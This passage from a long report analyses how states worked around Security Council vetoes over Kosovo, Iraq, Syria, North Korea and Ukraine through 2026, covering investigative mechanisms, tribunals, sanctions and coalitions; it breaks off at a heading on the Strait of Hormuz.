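The commission hoped that the Assembly would adopt its framework as a declaration, but the Assembly never did.

### The Council returns to Kosovo

Russia had condemned the war but kept working with Western governments in the Group of Eight (G8), which consisted of Russia and seven large industrial democracies. On 6 May the G8 foreign ministers agreed on principles for a settlement. On 3 June Milosevic accepted terms delivered by Finland's president, Martti Ahtisaari, and the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin.

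A week later the Council adopted Resolution 1244, which Russia co-sponsored, by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, Welcoming Yugoslavia's Acceptance of Peace Principles, Authorizes Civil, Security Presence* (1999), the Council authorised an international force with "substantial" NATO participation and, this time, the use of "all necessary means". The resolution put Kosovo's civilian government under a UN mission. It also reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity, which probably made it easier for Russia to accept.

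Resolution 1244 did not make the bombing retroactively lawful. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos cite the lawyer Bruno Simma's point that the Council must often build on situations that illegal acts have created.

The Council set up the two missions for 12 months, to continue afterwards "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Any permanent member can therefore veto their closure. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and the United States and most European governments recognised it, but the resolution stayed in force. Kosovo Online's *Resolution 1244 adopted 26 years ago* (2025) reports that Serbia still cites it as a guarantee of its territory, while Western governments seldom mention it.

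### Iraq and the abandoned second resolution

On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. It found Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm, gave it a "final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences". Members also agreed to meet again if inspectors reported further breaches. They did not settle whether the Council would have to take another decision before anyone used force, and this ambiguity made the unanimous vote possible. The US ambassador said the text contained no "hidden triggers" but did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions. China, France and Russia said it ruled out any automatic use of force.

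Britain, Spain and the United States proposed a second resolution on 24 February 2003, declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. Bulgaria supported it. China, France, Germany, Russia and Syria opposed it, and the other six members would not commit. On 10 March the French president, Jacques Chirac, said that France would vote no "whatever the circumstances". A week later the sponsors withdrew it without a vote, and Britain blamed the French threat. But the sponsors had never secured the nine votes they needed, so they would probably have lost even if no member had a veto.

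The invasion began on 20 March. The American and British governments argued that three Council resolutions, read together, already authorised it. In Resolution 678 of 1990, the Council had allowed force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area. In Resolution 687 of 1991, it had set the terms of a ceasefire, including Iraq's disarmament. The governments argued that the ceasefire suspended the authority to use force but did not end it. In Resolution 1441, the Council found that Iraq had broken those terms and gave it a last chance to comply. On the governments' argument, the authority revived when Iraq failed to do so. The Irish Times' *Lord Goldsmith sets out his advice on legality of action against Iraq* reports the version of this argument that the British attorney general gave to Parliament on 17 March.

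Peter Goldsmith had been less certain ten days earlier, in confidential advice to the prime minister, Tony Blair. He wrote that the position was unclear, with arguments on both sides, and that a second resolution was the safest course, according to JURIST's *Iraq war legal advice [UK AG]* (2005). He accepted only that a "reasonable case" could be made for reviving the authority of 1990, and that it needed strong factual grounds. The government released the advice two years later (Goldsmith, 2005, *Full text*). In it, Goldsmith also found no legal basis for Blair's suggestion that Britain might disregard an "unreasonable" veto, because the Charter does not require a permanent member to be reasonable.

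The British case therefore depended on who decided whether Iraq had failed to comply. *Advice on the legal basis for military action*, part of the official Iraq Inquiry's report, shows that Goldsmith's office sought confirmation of Blair's own view on Iraq's compliance before the war. Blair thus decided a question that most Council members thought the Council should decide.

### The replies to the revival argument

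Opponents of the war attacked each step of the argument. They argued that the Council had authorised force in 1990 to free Kuwait, which the coalition had done by 1991. The Council had then set the ceasefire terms and kept the decision on further steps for itself, so individual members could not declare the ceasefire over. Its promise to meet again under Resolution 1441 would have meant little if any member could go to war whatever the others said. Even a revived authority to disarm Iraq would hardly have covered occupying the country and removing its government, and Goldsmith himself had warned that regime change could not be the objective.

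Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the British Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, resigned over the decision, as Bindman recounts in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war*. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the invasion illegal in September 2004. The Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, took no position on legality but found that Britain had undermined the Council's authority by acting without majority support there.

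The critics have the better legal argument, mainly because the revival theory lets a few governments use an old Security Council mandate after the Council has declined to renew it.

### The coalition and the missing weapons

The White House eventually listed almost 50 countries as members of its "coalition of the willing". Most gave political support or permission to fly over their territory, and some, such as Iceland and Palau, had no armed forces. Only Britain (about 46,000 personnel), Australia (about 2,000) and Poland (about 200) joined the United States in sending troops to fight on the ground in the invasion. Turkey's parliament refused to let American soldiers attack from its territory. Arab League ministers demanded an immediate withdrawal, with only Kuwait objecting.

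The governments' main stated reason for war was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. UN inspectors had returned in November 2002, and their head, Hans Blix, told the Council on 7 March 2003 that they needed months more. The head of the IAEA reported the same day that he had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. After the invasion, the coalition's own Iraq Survey Group searched for more than a year. It found only a small number of old chemical shells and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

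The Council took up Iraq again after the invasion. In May 2003 it recognised Britain and the United States as occupying powers and lifted most sanctions, and in October it authorised a multinational force under American command. Neither resolution approved the invasion. The occupiers ran the country, and the UN withdrew most of its staff after a bomb killed 22 people at its Baghdad headquarters in August.

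### Why the two coalitions met different responses

Outsiders could check much of the case for acting in Kosovo. OSCE monitors had investigated the killings at Račak, and refugees were crossing into neighbouring countries. The case against Iraq rested largely on intelligence that other governments could not examine, and the inspectors who could test it in Iraq did not confirm it.

Kosovo's region also largely supported intervention. European Union leaders endorsed the aims of the air campaign as it began, although Greece had doubts. Most of Iraq's neighbours, by contrast, opposed the invasion. The participants' influence mattered more than their number. The United States supplied most of the military power in both wars, but France and Germany joined it over Kosovo and opposed it over Iraq.

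In 1999 two permanent members opposed using force over Kosovo, but the Council refused to condemn NATO for doing so. In 2003 the sponsors of a resolution on Iraq could not win a majority. The claim that a veto had kept the Council from doing its duty was therefore plausible for Kosovo but weak for Iraq. NATO also needed less from the Council after its campaign, because Yugoslavia had accepted the settlement and Russia had helped negotiate it.

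### A gap in the law, or a hole in the ban on force?

Defenders of the Kosovo war argue that the Charter should not let one government protect another that is committing atrocities. Slovenia's ambassador told the Council in 1999 that its responsibility for peace was "primary, but not exclusive". On the day the bombing began, Annan said that force might sometimes be legitimate in the pursuit of peace, but he insisted that the Council should be involved in any decision to use it (*Secretary-General Deeply Regrets Yugoslav Rejection of Political Settlement*, Annan, 1999). That September he asked the Assembly whether a coalition ready to stop the Rwandan genocide of 1994 should have stood aside because it had no Council mandate.

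Some lawyers would keep the ban on force intact and treat a case like Kosovo as a breach with mitigating circumstances. Thomas Franck, for example, thought such a breach should carry reduced or only nominal consequences. This avoids creating a new right to intervene, but someone must still judge which breaches deserve leniency. The ban restrains little if each state judges for itself, and a permanent member can veto the decision if the Council judges.

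The lawyer Vaughan Lowe foresaw that if NATO called Kosovo a unique case that set no precedent, other states would call their own wars unique too. In 2008 Russia cited the recognition of Kosovo's independence when it recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia. On 18 March 2014 President Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo's secession to justify annexing Crimea, and recalled that NATO had bombed Belgrade without a Council resolution.

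Russia had strategic reasons to take Crimea and might well have done so without the Kosovo precedent. The two cases also differed greatly, since Crimea had seen no mass killing or expulsion and NATO did not annex Kosovo. The comparison did not persuade many governments, and the General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. But Kosovo made it harder for Western governments to present themselves as consistent defenders of the Charter, and invading Iraq on a weaker case made it harder still.

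Most governments have refused to change the law. In 1999 the Group of 77, a bloc of 132 developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention. UN members accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide and other mass atrocities at the 2005 World Summit, but they left any use of force for that purpose to the Security Council. Britain still claimed a right to act without the Council when it considered striking Syria in 2013.

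## 2011 to 2026: Investigators for Syria and North Korea after Russian vetoes

On 21 August 2013, a rocket attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, and Britain considered striking Syria in response. UN inspectors already in the country soon confirmed that the rockets had carried sarin, a nerve agent, but their mandate did not let them identify the attacker. Western governments blamed President Bashar al-Assad's army, while Russia, his main ally on the Council, blamed the rebels. To avoid American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn and agreed to surrender its chemical weapons under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty.

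Syria's war began in 2011, after Assad's forces fired on protesters. That August the UN Human Rights Council, which has 47 members and no veto, created a commission of inquiry. The commission documented atrocities, working mostly from outside Syria because the government rarely let it in. Russia and China cast their first veto on Syria in October 2011. In May 2014 they vetoed a draft resolution referring the war to the International Criminal Court, which could not otherwise investigate because Syria had never joined it.

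### The joint inspectors, 2015 to 2017

Chlorine attacks on rebel-held towns continued after Syria joined the convention. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission in 2014, but it too could only establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon. On 7 August 2015 the Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. Three officials led the mechanism, and the Council required Syria to cooperate with it. The mandate lasted a year, and the Council renewed it once.

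The joint inspectors graded their evidence as overwhelming, substantial, sufficient or insufficient, and named a perpetrator only when the evidence was at least sufficient. By October 2016 they had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one attack with mustard gas. The United States imposed sanctions on 18 Syrian officials in January 2017, citing these findings. When Western governments asked the Council for sanctions the next month, nine members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the draft resolution.

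On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in Syria. The joint inspectors were due to report on the attack by 26 October. On 24 October Russia vetoed a one-year renewal of their mandate, saying the Council should read the report first. The inspectors then blamed the Syrian government. Russia vetoed another renewal on 16 November and a 30-day extension on 17 November, the day the mandate expired. A rival draft on Russia's terms, which would have required the inspectors to reopen the Khan Shaykhun case, won only four votes.

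Russia's criticism of the investigation had some substance. The inspectors had judged Khan Shaykhun too dangerous to visit, so they relied on samples that other people had collected. But the sarin contained unusual impurities that matched a precursor chemical from Syria's stockpile, which was hard to explain if the rebels had made the sarin. Russia also had a stake in the result, since its air force was fighting on Assad's side.

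### An evidence archive under the General Assembly

A year earlier, the General Assembly had worked around the veto that stopped the Security Council from referring Syria to the International Criminal Court. On 21 December 2016 it adopted Resolution 71/248, drafted by Liechtenstein, by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions. The resolution created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), which gathers and analyses evidence of crimes by any side in Syria and prepares case files for courts that have jurisdiction or may gain it later.

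Russia told the UN in February 2017 that the Assembly had exceeded its powers by creating IIIM. It argued that the Assembly has no prosecutorial powers and so could not give any to a subsidiary body, that Syria had not consented, and that Article 12 barred the Assembly from acting while the Council was dealing with the war. Supporters replied that IIIM cannot charge, arrest or summon anyone, and that the courts it helps rely on their own jurisdiction. The supporters' argument is stronger, because the World Court had already accepted in 1962 that the Assembly may create bodies without coercive powers. Syria's refusal kept IIIM out of the country for eight years, but staff in Geneva still collected evidence elsewhere.

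IIIM has no expiry date, so no veto can close it, but it can run short of money. It was first funded by donations and joined the UN's regular budget in 2020. According to IIIM's *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026), its resources have not grown since then. The proposed budget for 2026 cut them by 14.5 per cent and removed 12 posts. At the end of January 2026, IIIM had 54 people in regular posts and another 16 donor-funded posts. It has turned down some requests for analysis and witness interviews, and takes longer to answer others.

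### The chemical-weapons treaty gets its own investigators

On 7 April 2018, less than five months after the joint inspectors' mandate ended, a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. Three days later, 12 Council members voted for an American draft resolution to create a new team of investigators, but Russia vetoed it.

Britain then took the question to the OPCW, where a two-thirds majority of members voting can decide substantive matters. Britain also held Russia responsible for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, which gave it another reason to want an organisation that could assign blame. On 27 June, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify those who used chemical weapons in Syria. In November they voted 99 to 27 for a budget that covered the work. The Investigation and Identification Team started in June 2019 (OPCW, 2026).

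Russia objected that the convention gives the OPCW only technical tasks and that the Council alone can assign responsibility. But the convention also requires member states to take measures against a member that breaks it, and they can hardly do this without deciding who broke it.

The team names a perpetrator if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that party was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The team does not judge whether any individual is guilty.

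| Report | Attack | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Syrian air force, with sarin twice and chlorine once |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Syrian air force, with chlorine |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Syrian air force, with chlorine |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Islamic State group, with mustard gas |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Syrian air force, with chlorine |

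The team wrote that on 30 March 2017 a Su-22 of the 50th Brigade flew from Shayrat airbase and dropped a sarin bomb that affected at least 60 people (quoted in Al-Bab, 2020). *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack* (Arab News, 2026) reports that for the Kafr Zeita attack, the investigators interviewed dozens of witnesses, analysed samples and reviewed satellite images.

Assad's government refused to work with the team and called its Saraqib report "fabricated" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*). Syria first cooperated in the Kafr Zeita case, after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 (Table.Media, *OPCW*, 2026).

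OPCW members could also penalise Syria themselves. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. The suspension embarrassed Syria but did little to weaken its army.

### North Korea: eleven governments replace a UN panel

In June 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, the Council created a panel of experts to monitor its sanctions on the country. The panel eventually had eight members, including one each from China and Russia. On 28 March 2024, 13 Council members voted to extend its mandate for another year, but Russia vetoed the draft and China abstained. The panel closed on 30 April.

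Russia said the sanctions were outdated and wanted the Council to set an end date for them. It was also buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, in breach of those sanctions. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, writes that the panel's last report, about 600 pages long, documented several Russian violations.

In October 2024 Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the monitoring. They did not need a UN vote to do this, because governments may publish what they know about violations of a Council resolution that is still in force.

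The MSMT published three reports in its first two years:

- In May 2025 it reported on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, including arms transfers and Russian training for North Korean troops. It estimated that Russian ships had carried up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds from North Korea in 2024.
- In October 2025 it reported that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency between January and September, after $1.2 billion in 2024. One theft, from the exchange Bybit, accounted for $1.4 billion, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US State Department later put the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026).
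- In September 2026 it reported on North Koreans working abroad, whom the Council had ordered all countries to send home by the end of 2019. It estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 of them were still working in at least 17 countries, and that they had earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Nearly all were in China and Russia, and some were making military drones in Tatarstan, a Russian region.

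These ranges are wide because the MSMT cannot visit the workplaces in China and Russia. The participating governments say in the MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) that they used their own information and open sources and could not verify every media report they cite, but they express high confidence in their findings. Before publication they notified 35 countries, and they included in the report replies that gave substantial new information or described action taken.

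| | UN panel, 2009 to 2024 | MSMT, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | Security Council | Eleven governments |
| Chinese and Russian experts | One each | None |
| Information | Inquiries to all UN members, governments' intelligence, open sources | The eleven governments' information, open sources |
| Reports | Two a year, on the sanctions as a whole | Three in two years, each on one subject |
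| Who can act on them | The Council's sanctions committee, by consensus, for all UN members | Each government, under its own law |

The MSMT can write about Russia more freely than the UN panel could, because no Russian expert helps draft its reports. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to change a report that described Russian violations. But the MSMT's eleven governments are all American allies or close partners, so a country outside the group has more reason to suspect that they chose the evidence to suit their policy. North Korea calls the MSMT "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, according to The Standard's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*.

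The eleven governments do not consider their own team an adequate substitute for the panel. In a statement printed in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), they urged the Council to restore the panel with its former strength and structure. Restoring the panel would not restore enforcement, because the sanctions committee must agree unanimously to add a name to the UN list. In January 2022, two years before the panel closed, China and Russia blocked an American request to add five North Koreans.

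### Committees without chairs

By 2026 the sanctions committees were also in trouble. Each has the same 15 members as the Council, and one of the ten elected members normally chairs it. All 15 must agree on the chairs, and they treat the appointments as a package, so a dispute over one committee's chair holds up the rest.

In October 2025, the incoming and continuing elected members sent the permanent members a list of proposed chairs for 2026. The United States was the first to object, opposing Colombia as chair of the Haiti committee at a time of tension between the two countries' presidents, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Colombia gave up the post in December.

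The dispute over Iran proved harder to settle. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany had triggered a "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal to bring back UN sanctions on Iran. China and Russia consider that step invalid, so they refused any list that included a chair for the Iran committee, which in their view no longer exists. The Western members refused any list without one.

Colombia then proposed that the Iran committee meet and appoint its own chair, after which the Council would publish a list of all the other chairs. Britain, France and the United States accepted this compromise, but China and Russia did not, because the Iran committee would still have to meet. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, describes Russia's position as retaliation for the return of the sanctions, with implicit Chinese support (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute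 paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

Nobody has vetoed a resolution on the chairs. The majority can still win procedural votes. In March 2026, for example, the Council voted 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to hold a debate on Iran despite Chinese and Russian objections (United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*). The Council might also be able to vote on the chairs, but this would break with long practice and achieve little, because the committees decide by consensus.

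Meanwhile, the country that holds the Council's presidency each month has performed the chairs' most urgent duties, including processing requests for exemptions and holding discussions of expert reports. Some members want presidents to do no more than this, because the Council would be under less pressure to reach a deal if it functioned normally. The Working Group on Children and Armed Conflict has fallen behind on seven country reports. The Iran committee had not met in the year after its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. In September 2026, the same week that the Council discussed that committee's paralysis, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Council for breaking its inspection obligations.

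The North Korea committee still had no chair on 25 November. Latvia, the Council's president that month, was standing in, and the committee had amended one entry on its sanctions list on 13 November (VOA's *유엔 안보리, 대북제재 이행 비공개 논의…감시 체계 공백 장기화*). In September the eleven MSMT governments had asked the committee to examine their findings on workers abroad. On 1 December the Council could not agree on its programme for the month because of a proposed briefing on the Iran committee (allAfrica's *How Liberia Plans to Steer the Choice of the Next UN Secretary-General*).

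### What attribution achieved without enforcement

Attribution did not reliably deter further attacks. The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun came just over seven months after the joint inspectors first blamed Syrian government forces for using chlorine. Attribution was also too slow to guide an immediate response, so governments that wanted to act at once relied on their own intelligence. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after Khan Shaykhun, more than six months before the inspectors reported. Britain, France and the United States bombed Syrian chemical sites a week after Douma, and the OPCW team named the attacker almost five years later.

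Findings have been more useful for sanctions, although their influence is hard to measure. On 28 October 2026 the MSMT governments and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and workers abroad (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). In a message quoted in Enikos' *Βόρεια Κορέα*, Japan's foreign ministry said the sanctions built on the MSMT's reporting. But the governments that imposed them had supplied much of the evidence and could have acted without publishing it. The reports probably matter more to banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and employers in other countries, which can use them to avoid illegal business. The reports can have little effect on an employer in Russia whose government arranges North Korean workers' visas.

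National courts have produced the clearest results. Several European countries let their courts try war crimes committed abroad by foreigners, so prosecutors there did not need the Council to refer Syria to an international court. By 31 January 2026, IIIM had received 544 requests for help from 17 jurisdictions. The requests concerned 362 investigations and prosecutions, and IIIM had assisted with 259. It contributed to convictions in Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, including Sweden's first for genocide against the Yazidis, a religious minority that the Islamic State group attacked. IIIM does not say how many of these cases would have failed without it, and prosecutors also had evidence from their own police and from Syrian activists.

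The courts could reach only suspects who could be arrested. IIIM also supported French investigations that led to warrants for Assad over attacks on civilians and journalists, but he fled to Russia when he lost power. In July 2025 France's highest court cancelled an earlier warrant for him over the Ghouta attack, because he was still president, and therefore immune, when judges issued it. Once he was out of office, French judges could issue new warrants.

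It also gave investigators access to Syria. IIIM's head arrived in Damascus within two weeks, and his staff have since collected evidence there for courts abroad on Assad's prisons and chemical weapons. In May 2026 the OPCW reported finding dozens of chemical weapons that Assad's government had never declared (Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). SNHR, a Syrian human-rights group, reports that investigators have recovered bombs of types compatible with those in the documented attacks.

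Syria's new government has been slower to let IIIM stay. As of January 2026, it had not answered a May 2025 request to open an IIIM office in Damascus and was approving visits one at a time. Syrian courts also cannot freely use IIIM's archive, because its founding rules allow it to share evidence only for trials that meet international standards and cannot end in a death sentence, and Syrian law still allows execution.

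## 2022 to 2026: Ukraine's courts and coalitions, and the Board of Peace

Russia's vetoes on Syria and North Korea protected its partners. On 25 February 2022, the day after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution about its own war. Albania and the United States had proposed the text, which deplored Russia's aggression and demanded a withdrawal. Eleven members voted for it, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) abstained.

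Two days later the same eleven members called an emergency special session of the General Assembly under Uniting for Peace. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. Only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria voted with Russia.

Support was lower when the Assembly considered penalties. In October 2022, 143 members voted to reject Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions. But only 93 had voted that April to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council, and 94 voted in November for Russia to pay reparations. The suspension took effect at once because the Assembly elects that council's members and may suspend them, while the other two resolutions were recommendations.

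American policy changed under President Donald Trump. On 24 February 2025, the United States voted with Russia against an Assembly resolution drafted by Ukraine and its European allies, which still passed by 93 votes to 18. The same day, the Security Council adopted an American resolution, with Russia's support, that called for a swift end to the war without naming an aggressor. A year later, the United States abstained when the Assembly voted 107 to 12, with 51 abstentions, to demand an immediate ceasefire, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Marks 'Grim' Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine*. Ukrainska Pravda's *US abstains from vote on UN resolution supporting lasting peace in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the United States had first tried to remove the references to Ukraine's territorial integrity, but only 11 countries supported its amendments.

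Ukraine's supporters meanwhile built several bodies that needed neither the Council nor Russia.

| Body | Legal basis | Members | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of Damage | Council of Europe agreement, May 2023 | 44 states and the EU | Recording claims |
| Claims commission | Convention of December 2025, open to any state | 35 states and the EU have signed | 13 ratifications short |
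| Special tribunal for aggression | Agreement between Ukraine and the Council of Europe, June 2025 | 36 states and the EU declared in May 2026 that they would join | At least six ratifications short |
| Arms-supply group | No treaty; Article 51 allows the aid | 57 countries | Meeting regularly |
| Oil price cap | Each member's own law | Founded by the G7 countries, the EU and Australia | In force, at different prices |
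| Multinational force | Ukraine's invitation | 24 committed states | Not deployed |

### The damage, and who would pay for it

The first three bodies are part of the Council of Europe's framework. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, had expelled Russia in March 2022, so Russia had no vote there.

Ukrainians file claims with the Register through Diia, their government's digital platform. The Register records claims for loss, injury and damage but does not judge them. According to Mayer Brown's *International Claims Commission To Be Established For Ukraine Reparations* (2026), it had received 86,000 claims by January 2026, all from individuals, because companies and public bodies could not yet apply.

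The claims commission will decide how much each claimant should get. The convention takes effect three months after 25 signatories have ratified it, as long as those countries contributed at least half of the Register's 2025 budget (Bereziuk, 2026, *Compensation for Damage caused by the Russian Aggression*). Ukraine ratified it in April 2026 and the Netherlands in September. In late November, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said how many more ratifications were needed (Fakti.bg, *Ukraine calls for swift ratifications of tribunal against Russia*).

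Under international law Russia owes reparations for an unlawful war, but it has not joined the convention and the commission cannot make it pay. Russia would also veto any Security Council order like the one imposed on Iraq. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council set up a compensation commission and ordered a levy on Iraqi oil revenue to fund it. That commission had paid out about $52 billion by 2022.

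Most proposals therefore rely on the Russian central bank's frozen reserves. About €210 billion of these are in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a Belgian financial clearing house. International law normally protects a central bank's property abroad. European governments can defend the freeze as a countermeasure if the law allows states that were not themselves injured to take one. Confiscation is harder to defend, because a countermeasure should be reversible and governments cannot return money that Ukraine has spent.

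In December 2025 EU leaders considered lending Russia's frozen reserves to Ukraine against future reparations. Belgium feared that it would have to repay Russia if a court ruled against the plan, and the leaders agreed instead to borrow €90 billion on the markets for Ukraine. Ukraine must repay that loan only if it receives reparations. The money supports its budget and army, while the compensation fund meant to pay claimants does not exist yet.

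### A tribunal that must wait for Putin

In March 2023 the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children from Ukraine. The court can try Russians for war crimes in Ukraine but not for aggression, because Russia is not a member and would veto a referral by the Security Council.

The special tribunal is based on Ukraine's power to prosecute aggression on its own territory. President Volodymyr Zelensky and the Council of Europe's secretary general, Alain Berset, signed the agreement on 25 June 2025.

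Under customary international law, serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers are immune from other countries' criminal courts. In 2002 the International Court of Justice upheld this immunity for a Congolese foreign minister whom Belgium wanted to arrest, but added that such a person might face "certain international criminal courts". The Security Council's tribunal for Yugoslavia had indicted Slobodan Milosevic in 1999, while he was president. Lawyers disagree on whether a court that rests on one country's jurisdiction and a regional organisation is international enough to indict a serving leader.

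Under the drafters' compromise, the prosecutor may investigate Putin, his prime minister and his foreign minister and file indictments against them, but the judges must then suspend each case until the accused leaves office or Russia waives the immunity. Generals, other officials and former leaders have no such protection, and the tribunal can try them in their absence. Immunity therefore remains an obstacle to trying the three most important suspects while they hold office, although Ukraine's prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko, said in May 2026 that immunities "are not an obstacle", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Special Tribunal moves toward real launch*.

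Endorsement by a large majority of the General Assembly might have given the drafters a stronger claim to override immunity. The reparations vote of November 2022 suggested that they might not get that majority, and Britain, France and the United States were wary of a precedent that others could use against their own leaders.

The tribunal's membership has not made up for this. Australia and Costa Rica were the only non-European countries among the 36 that joined in May 2026, and four EU members (Bulgaria, Hungary, Malta and Slovakia) stayed out, according to Investor.bg's *36 държави се присъединиха към Специалния трибунал за престъплението агресия срещу Украйна*. Gianluca Esposito, the Council of Europe's director general for human rights, told a UN event that October that the tribunal's legitimacy would depend on broad and varied participation. A country that has not joined has no duty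 to arrest anyone for the tribunal.

The tribunal is also far from its first trial. Anderson (2026) writes in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its “skeleton phase”* that it still has many questions to settle. In this first phase, member states choose 15 judges for a roster, hire core staff and adopt rules, but the tribunal hears no cases. A peace deal could also undermine it, since a 2025 American draft included a general amnesty.

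### Weapons, oil and soldiers

Article 51 allowed governments to send Ukraine weapons immediately. Russia's only lawful way to stop them was a Council arms embargo, which Britain, France or the United States would have vetoed.

The United States founded the Ukraine Defense Contact Group in April 2022 at Ramstein, its air base in Germany. Ukraine presents its needs to the group, and each government decides what to give. Britain and Germany took over as chairs in 2025. The group held its 37th meeting in Brussels on 17 November 2026, and VOA reports that Germany and Norway announced another purchase of American weapons for Ukraine, with air defence as the priority. The group has continued since the United States stopped leading it, but its members still rely on American weapons production.

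The oil price cap works through companies. When it began in December 2022, firms in the participating countries insured most of the world's tankers. The governments let these firms insure, finance or carry Russian crude only if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. China and India never joined and can pay more than the cap, but then they have to find ships and insurance elsewhere. Russia responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners and insurers.

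The EU later lowered its cap and tied it to market prices. When oil prices jumped in 2026, the formula would have raised the cap sharply, so on 23 July the member states froze it at $44, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions*. Greece held up the deal until it won an exemption for ships carrying Russian liquefied gas from the Arctic. The freeze lasts until July 2027 unless exceptional market developments justify an earlier change, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *21st EU Sanctions Package* (2026). The United States has not lowered its own cap.

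Russia earned $102 billion from crude exports in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, mainly because war in the Gulf had cut supplies from the region. The figures are from a European Commission review described in The Kyiv Independent's *EU report confirms Trump threw Russian energy sector an economic lifeline* (2026). The Commission estimates that Russia would have earned $30 billion more from seaborne crude without the oil price cap, and that the shadow fleet has cost Russia more than $10 billion. The Commission is judging its own policy, and nobody knows exactly what buyers would otherwise have paid, but the estimates suggest that the cap reduced Russia's income without coming close to ending it.

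During 2026, European governments temporarily detained at least 13 tankers suspected of belonging to the shadow fleet. Ukrainian strikes on refineries have left Russia short of petrol, and in early December France and Britain gathered some 40 countries in Paris to discuss penalties for those who insure or register tankers carrying fuel into Russia. MarineLink's *Ukraine Allies Weigh Sanctions on Oil Shipments to Russia* reports that some EU members oppose the idea.

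France and Britain also lead the planned Multinational Force Ukraine. On 6 January 2026 they signed a declaration with Ukraine that provides for military hubs across the country, protected weapons stores, and help rebuilding Ukraine's army. The force may use arms to carry out its mission and protect itself. It will deploy only if fighting has stopped, Ukraine asks for it, and binding security guarantees are in place, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Zelenskyj odmítá misi NATO, evropské vojáky po příměří ale chce*. Zelensky preferred this to a NATO mission, which any of the alliance's 32 members could block.

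The Week's *‘Coalition of the willing’ to hold first military exercise* (2026) reports that 24 states have committed to the coalition. Its force has a headquarters and, since July 2026, a British commander, but no government has published how many soldiers it would send. Poland, which agreed to host the first exercise, has repeatedly ruled out sending soldiers. Russia has said it would treat foreign troops in Ukraine as legitimate targets. Because the force would deploy only after a ceasefire, Russia can delay it by continuing to fight.

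### A coalition for the Strait of Hormuz

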